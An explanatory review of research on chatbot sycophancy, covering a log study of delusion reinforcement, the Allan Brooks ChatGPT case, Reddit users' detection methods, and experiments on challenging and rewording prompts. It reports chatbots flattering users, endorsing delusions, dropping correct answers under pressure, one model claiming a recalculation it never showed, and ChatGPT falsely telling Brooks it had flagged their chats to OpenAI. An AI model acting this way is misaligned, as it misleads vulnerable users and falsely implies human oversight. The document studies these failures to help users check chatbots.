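A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but five turns later the effect has almost vanished, at 0.003. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional message is still about 0.32 after five turns, which raises the odds of another delusional reply by more than a third. Because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, these effects accumulated and, on average, roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply.

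If this is right, the chatbot was mostly agreeing with its own earlier messages. Users would find this harder to notice, because if they looked back for contradictions, they would see replies that had been consistent for a long time, as an honest adviser's might be.

One weakness of the model, however, is that a delusional message may follow another without being caused by it, since a conversation about a conscious machine tends to stay on that subject. Gemini also received the three preceding messages with each one it labelled, which could make neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't establish cause and effect, and that an experiment capable of doing so would be unethical.

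### Allan Brooks and fifty reality checks

The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, shows how a user's attempts to check a chatbot can fail. The New York Times reported it in August 2025. According to Michigan Public (2026), Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 he asked it about pi. The conversation moved to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him he was creating a new framework. He came to believe that he had discovered a powerful formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next.

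By then OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so Brooks wasn't talking to the version that the public had objected to.

Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, puts the conversation at more than a million words and 300 hours. Futurism says it lasted 21 days and describes a 3,000-page record. These figures are consistent, since 3,000 pages at 330 words a page would hold about a million words. They imply that Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day on the conversation.

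He questioned what ChatGPT told him. According to the Times, as cited in an article excerpted in Briefly's *With AI chatbots, Big Tech is moving fast and breaking people*, he asked it more than 50 times whether his ideas were real, and each time it assured him that they were.

That is more than two checks a day, so Brooks had got past the first obstacle in truth-default theory, which is thinking to ask. But he was asking the source he doubted. If ChatGPT would have reassured him whether or not his ideas were sound, repeated reassurances gave him no more evidence than the first. The conversation was also already full of ChatGPT's enthusiasm, which by Mehta and colleagues' account would have made more enthusiasm likely. Each answer may have felt to Brooks like another test that his theory had passed.

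Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of the transcript in October 2025. According to the Chinese edition of Nolan's article, he found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. A user can't check such a claim from inside the chat, and might find it reassuring to think that the company is watching.

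Brooks broke free after about three weeks, with help from a second chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not been part of the earlier conversation and had only the information he gave it. That may have mattered more than which company made it. A new ChatGPT conversation without memory might also have told him the truth, and in the *FIGS* tests a later Gemini model was the most sycophantic of the eight models tested. Brooks may also have been readier to hear bad news by then, and nobody can rerun the case to check.

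According to Nolan, Brooks had no history of mental illness, so his case shows that this can happen even to someone without one. A single case can't show how often it happens. Further reports about him add little, because most retell the same transcript. For example, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, draws on press coverage. The case may also overlap with the log study. Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for putting them in touch with participants, and some of their participants had shared their logs with journalists.

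The publicity may have helped other users, though. CBS News interviewed a man named Nicholls. ChatGPT had told him that he had discovered a new method of training AI, and he spent six months and a lot of money on the idea and withdrew from his family. Then he saw a television segment about Brooks. Someone in that position can learn from a stranger's story that the chatbot says such things to other people too, as users learned from each other's examples in April 2025.

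### Changes since 2025

Most of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. After the April update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users rated the model well. GPT-5 accounted for 11.8% of the messages with a known model in Moore and colleagues' logs. The researchers still found sycophancy and delusions in its conversations, but had too little data to say whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. Later models also had the problem in the *FIGS* tests.

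There appears to be no comparable study of real conversations with the models of late 2026, and outside researchers usually can't do one because the companies hold the logs. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If such groups had logs from before and after an update, they could measure how much a model's sycophancy had changed and how many users remarked on it.

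## Checks that users run themselves

Users who suspect that a chatbot is flattering them can test it themselves, and many people say they do.

### What Reddit users report

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on r/ChatGPT, a forum with 11.2 million members on the website Reddit. They searched for 73 keywords, such as "flattery" and "sycophantic", and collected 3,600 posts from July to December 2025 with about 140,000 comments. They then used thematic analysis, which means reading the material, labelling the ideas that recur and grouping the labels into themes. Users described four main ways of detecting sycophancy:

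- **Stock praise.** They noticed replies that opened with words like "Beautiful" or "Perfect" whatever the question.
- **Things they already knew.** One user deliberately proposed weak ideas for a startup and reported that ChatGPT supported them regardless.
- **Other sources.** They put the same question to Claude or Gemini, searched the web, or compared versions of ChatGPT.
- **Reversals.** They noticed that ChatGPT changed its answer when they rephrased a question or objected.

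Comparing versions from memory is risky. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, although OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw for flattery that same month.

These posts can't show how often users notice sycophancy, because the researchers searched for people discussing it and so missed users who never noticed. They also didn't see the conversations that users complained about, and some of the chatbots' praise may have been deserved. The study's estimates of how common each theme was are rough, because they come from counting words across the whole collection, and keywords such as "letter" and "press" probably brought in unrelated discussions.

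By that rough count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and about 9% expressed serious concern. People dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation often wanted affirmation, and some credited it with saving their lives, so a person may keep using a flattering chatbot even after noticing the flattery.

### Compliments and planted mistakes

Looking for compliments is the easiest check, but it misses agreement that comes without them. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people found the chatbot most authentic when it took their side in a neutral tone. One Reddit user had learned to skip the compliments and read the content, which makes ChatGPT less irritating but doesn't correct any one-sided advice.

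A planted mistake is a better test because the user knows what the reply should be. It also helps her estimate how often the chatbot approves bad ideas, which she needs to know to judge how far to trust its approval. If the café owner submits ten flawed business plans and the chatbot approves eight, its approval of her own plan should give her little reassurance. Ten plans give only a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The flaws also have to be about as hard to spot as the mistakes she might really make.

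The result of a user's test may not carry over to another subject, so a user who tests a chatbot on arithmetic may learn little about how it will handle a personal quarrel. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven recent models whether people in short stories had acted wrongly, then replied with one line of disagreement. They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When the reply stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini gave way more than any other model on the moral questions but rarely changed its arithmetic answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only a modest share of its moral verdicts but most of its arithmetic answers.

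### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users can check an answer by asking "Are you sure?", but a sycophantic model may treat the question as a sign of disagreement and drop a correct answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite a 2023 experiment in which the question made ten models change an average of 46% of their answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four newer models on 200 reasoning and mathematics problems, replying "Are you sure?" in some runs and "You are wrong!" in others.

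| Model | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": correct answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": correct answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 answered 133 questions correctly at first, but only 67 after being asked "Are you sure?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost few of its correct answers when asked the same question, but most of them when told it was wrong. A user would need to know how her model reacts to each challenge before she could interpret a change of answer.

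On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, "Are you sure?" had much less effect, changing verdicts by two or three percentage points on average. GPT-6 Astra almost never changed its verdict, whatever the user said. But a repeated answer is weak confirmation, because the model's earlier answer is still in the conversation and the model tends to stick to it. When a model had happened to give a verdict it seldom reached, the researchers asked it to state its verdict again, without raising any objection. It switched to its usual verdict only about 42% as often as it would have if it had answered afresh.

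Reversals are ambiguous evidence of sycophancy too, because some models change their answers without any pressure. On some of the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers when simply asked again. Reddit users who count every reversal as sycophancy will therefore misjudge some of them.

When an answer can be worked out, a user who disagrees with the model can check whether its reply redoes the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when users disagreed, and it usually reached the right answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often changed its answer without recalculating. In one reply, it announced a careful recalculation but showed none and gave a new wrong number.

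It also helps not to suggest an answer. Gupta and colleagues found that three small models gave an answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the user's objection named it.

### Asking instead of telling

The wording of the first message matters as well. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements. The statements varied in three ways:

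- **Certainty:** a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") or a conviction ("I am convinced that...").
- **Perspective:** the belief or conviction belonged to "I" or to "the user".
- **Direction:** the statement affirmed the claim or denied it.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 messages ten times. Two models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on that scale. Replies were more sycophantic when a message expressed a belief than when it made a plain statement, and most sycophantic when it expressed a conviction. Messages worded as "I believe" also received more sycophantic replies than those worded as "the user believes".

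Dubois and colleagues attribute the rise to the user's certainty, but nearly all of it occurred between plain statements and statements of belief. A plain statement can sound more certain than "I believe", so the models may have been responding to being told that somebody held the view. The change from belief to conviction is a better test of certainty, and it made only a small difference.

The researchers then compared ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. They estimated that telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Having it rephrase the statement as a question before answering lowered them by about 62%. The reduction was about 81% when a separate model did the rephrasing and the answering model saw only the question. This is encouraging for users, who can reword a message in a few seconds. About 8% of the Reddit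 discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts, which take more effort to write and may help less.

The scores may exaggerate the benefit, though. A question contains no opinion to agree with, so a reply to it will score low for excessive agreement even if the advice is no better. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the study couldn't test whether rephrasing made the replies more accurate.

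The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, advises people to ask "Is X true?" rather than say they believe X. Asking a question isn't enough if the message still reveals what the user wants. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as which of two names to give a cat, and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

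Sounding unsure didn't help either. Nearly every model agreed more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?". This may be partly because "maybe" makes the claim weaker and so easier to accept.

Even among neutral questions, the wording changed how often the models said yes. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a model's own preference couldn't affect the average. The models said yes 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?", 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", and 31% of the time when the second question also named the alternative. A model could honestly say yes to both names if both were good enough. But a user who wants help choosing will learn more by naming both options and asking which is better.

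### A new conversation, a neutral retelling and a second model

Users can do something similar to Dubois and colleagues' most effective method by opening a new conversation and typing only the question. This removes the influence of earlier messages, so it is also one of the few ways to check for drift. The café owner could give a new conversation the facts about the rent and ask whether to sign the lease. She would need to turn memory off and include everything relevant she had told the chatbot since the old conversation began. If several new replies were as cautious as the chatbot's first ones, and its replies in the old conversation had become less cautious, she would have good reason to suspect drift.

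Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a model's ordinary sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues sent only opening messages, and the statements among them still drew sycophantic replies. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) started a new conversation for every message they sent to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. These versions were generally more sycophantic than the same models accessed through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. A chatbot may therefore be less frank in a new conversation in an ordinary app than published tests suggest.

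A user can retell a quarrel in the third person to hide which side she is on. Dubois and colleagues found that changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only a little, and less than an instruction not to be sycophantic did. But the new wording still identified the opinion as the user's. A story about two unnamed sisters would hide this better, unless the user described one sister's feelings at length and the other's in a sentence. However well disguised, the account contains only the facts she knows and chooses to mention.

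Asking a second model guards against the quirks of the first and can break a long run of agreement, as Gemini did for Allan Brooks. But two models may share a bias. Almost every model Parikh tested agreed more when the user stated a preference, so asking a different company's chatbot with the same wording would seldom remove that effect. Huang and Zhang also found a typical correlation of 0.92 between two models' moral verdicts. Some of that agreement arises because the stories had clear answers, but a second model's approval is still weaker evidence than an independent judge's. Disagreement between the models is often more useful, because it gives the user a specific point to look into.

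A user who checks a chatbot's answer with a second model should ask it the original question and leave out the first answer, because a persuasive but wrong answer could mislead the second model too. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models keep correct answers when they meet plausible but wrong arguments, including arguments written by other models. The models abandoned correct answers more often on topics such as moral disputes and law than on mathematics.

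### Telling both sides

Some Reddit users tested ChatGPT by writing as a different person. In a quarrel, the opponent is the most useful person to write as. Suppose a woman and her brother disagree about who should have paid for their mother's party. She asks for advice as herself in one conversation and as her brother in another, describing the dispute from that person's side each time.

When a user tests only one side of a question, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is being sycophantic, because it may already hold that opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that a small older model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies. It usually disagreed when the user said movies were better, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

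Suppose exactly one of the two is in the right and the sister has no idea which. The chatbot approves of 90% of people who are in the right and 80% of people who are in the wrong, and it judges each account separately.

| Whom the chatbot approves | Chance if she is right | Chance if he is right | Effect on her odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | None |
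| Only her | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Multiplied by 2.25 |
| Only him | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | Divided by 2.25 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | None |

If she had told only her own side, the chatbot's approval would have raised the probability that she is right from 50% to just 53%. If the chatbot then approves of her brother too, she should return to 50%, but if it approves only of her, she can go up to 69%.

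With a chatbot this sycophantic, the check settles little. It favors one sibling over the other in only 26% of cases, and even then it is wrong nearly a third of the time. A franker chatbot would help much more. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, an early version of the *ELEPHANT* paper, found that eight older models approved 42% of behaviour that forum readers had judged wrong. If the chatbot approved 42% of people in the wrong and still approved 90% of those in the right, approval of her alone would multiply her odds by about 12, for a probability of 93%. In general, if it approves a share *a* of people in the right and *b* of people in the wrong, approval of one side alone multiplies that side's odds by

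a(1 − b) ÷ b(1 − a)

A user can't easily look up these rates for her own chatbot. When Klem and Peters gave DeepSeek both sides of 1,000 disputes, it cleared both parties in 43% of them in the consumer app and in 82.3% through the programming interface. The model was the same in both cases, so a model's published score may be far from what its users encounter.

The calculation also assumes that the two accounts are equally fair. The sister knows her own reasons but has to guess at her brother's, and she may make his case sound weak without meaning to. The chatbot would then take her side in both conversations, and she would mistake her own slant for an independent judgment. Trying harder to imagine his view may not solve this. *ASIDE* (2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone else better after asking for that person's perspective, but not after being told to imagine it.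 If she and her brother are still speaking, he could write his own account.

Real quarrels also don't always have one person in the right. If both siblings behaved reasonably, a chatbot that approves of both is being honest. The user can avoid mistaking this for flattery by asking a question whose answer can't favor both siblings, such as who should pay the bill.

### The cost of checking

The quickest checks are the least informative. Asking "Are you sure?" takes a moment, but presenting both sides of a disagreement takes two written accounts, two new conversations and perhaps an awkward request to the other person. Few people would repeat even half of their conversations to see whether the answers stayed the same, so users have to choose which replies to check. They are unlikely to choose a sycophantic reply because it seldom surprises them.

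A user must also suspect a problem before she runs a check. ChatGPT's praise had deeply convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed, and the user lost that confidence only when other people began to say that the chatbot was designed to please users. The user then lost all motivation and gave up the project, although unreliable praise is not evidence that a project is bad.
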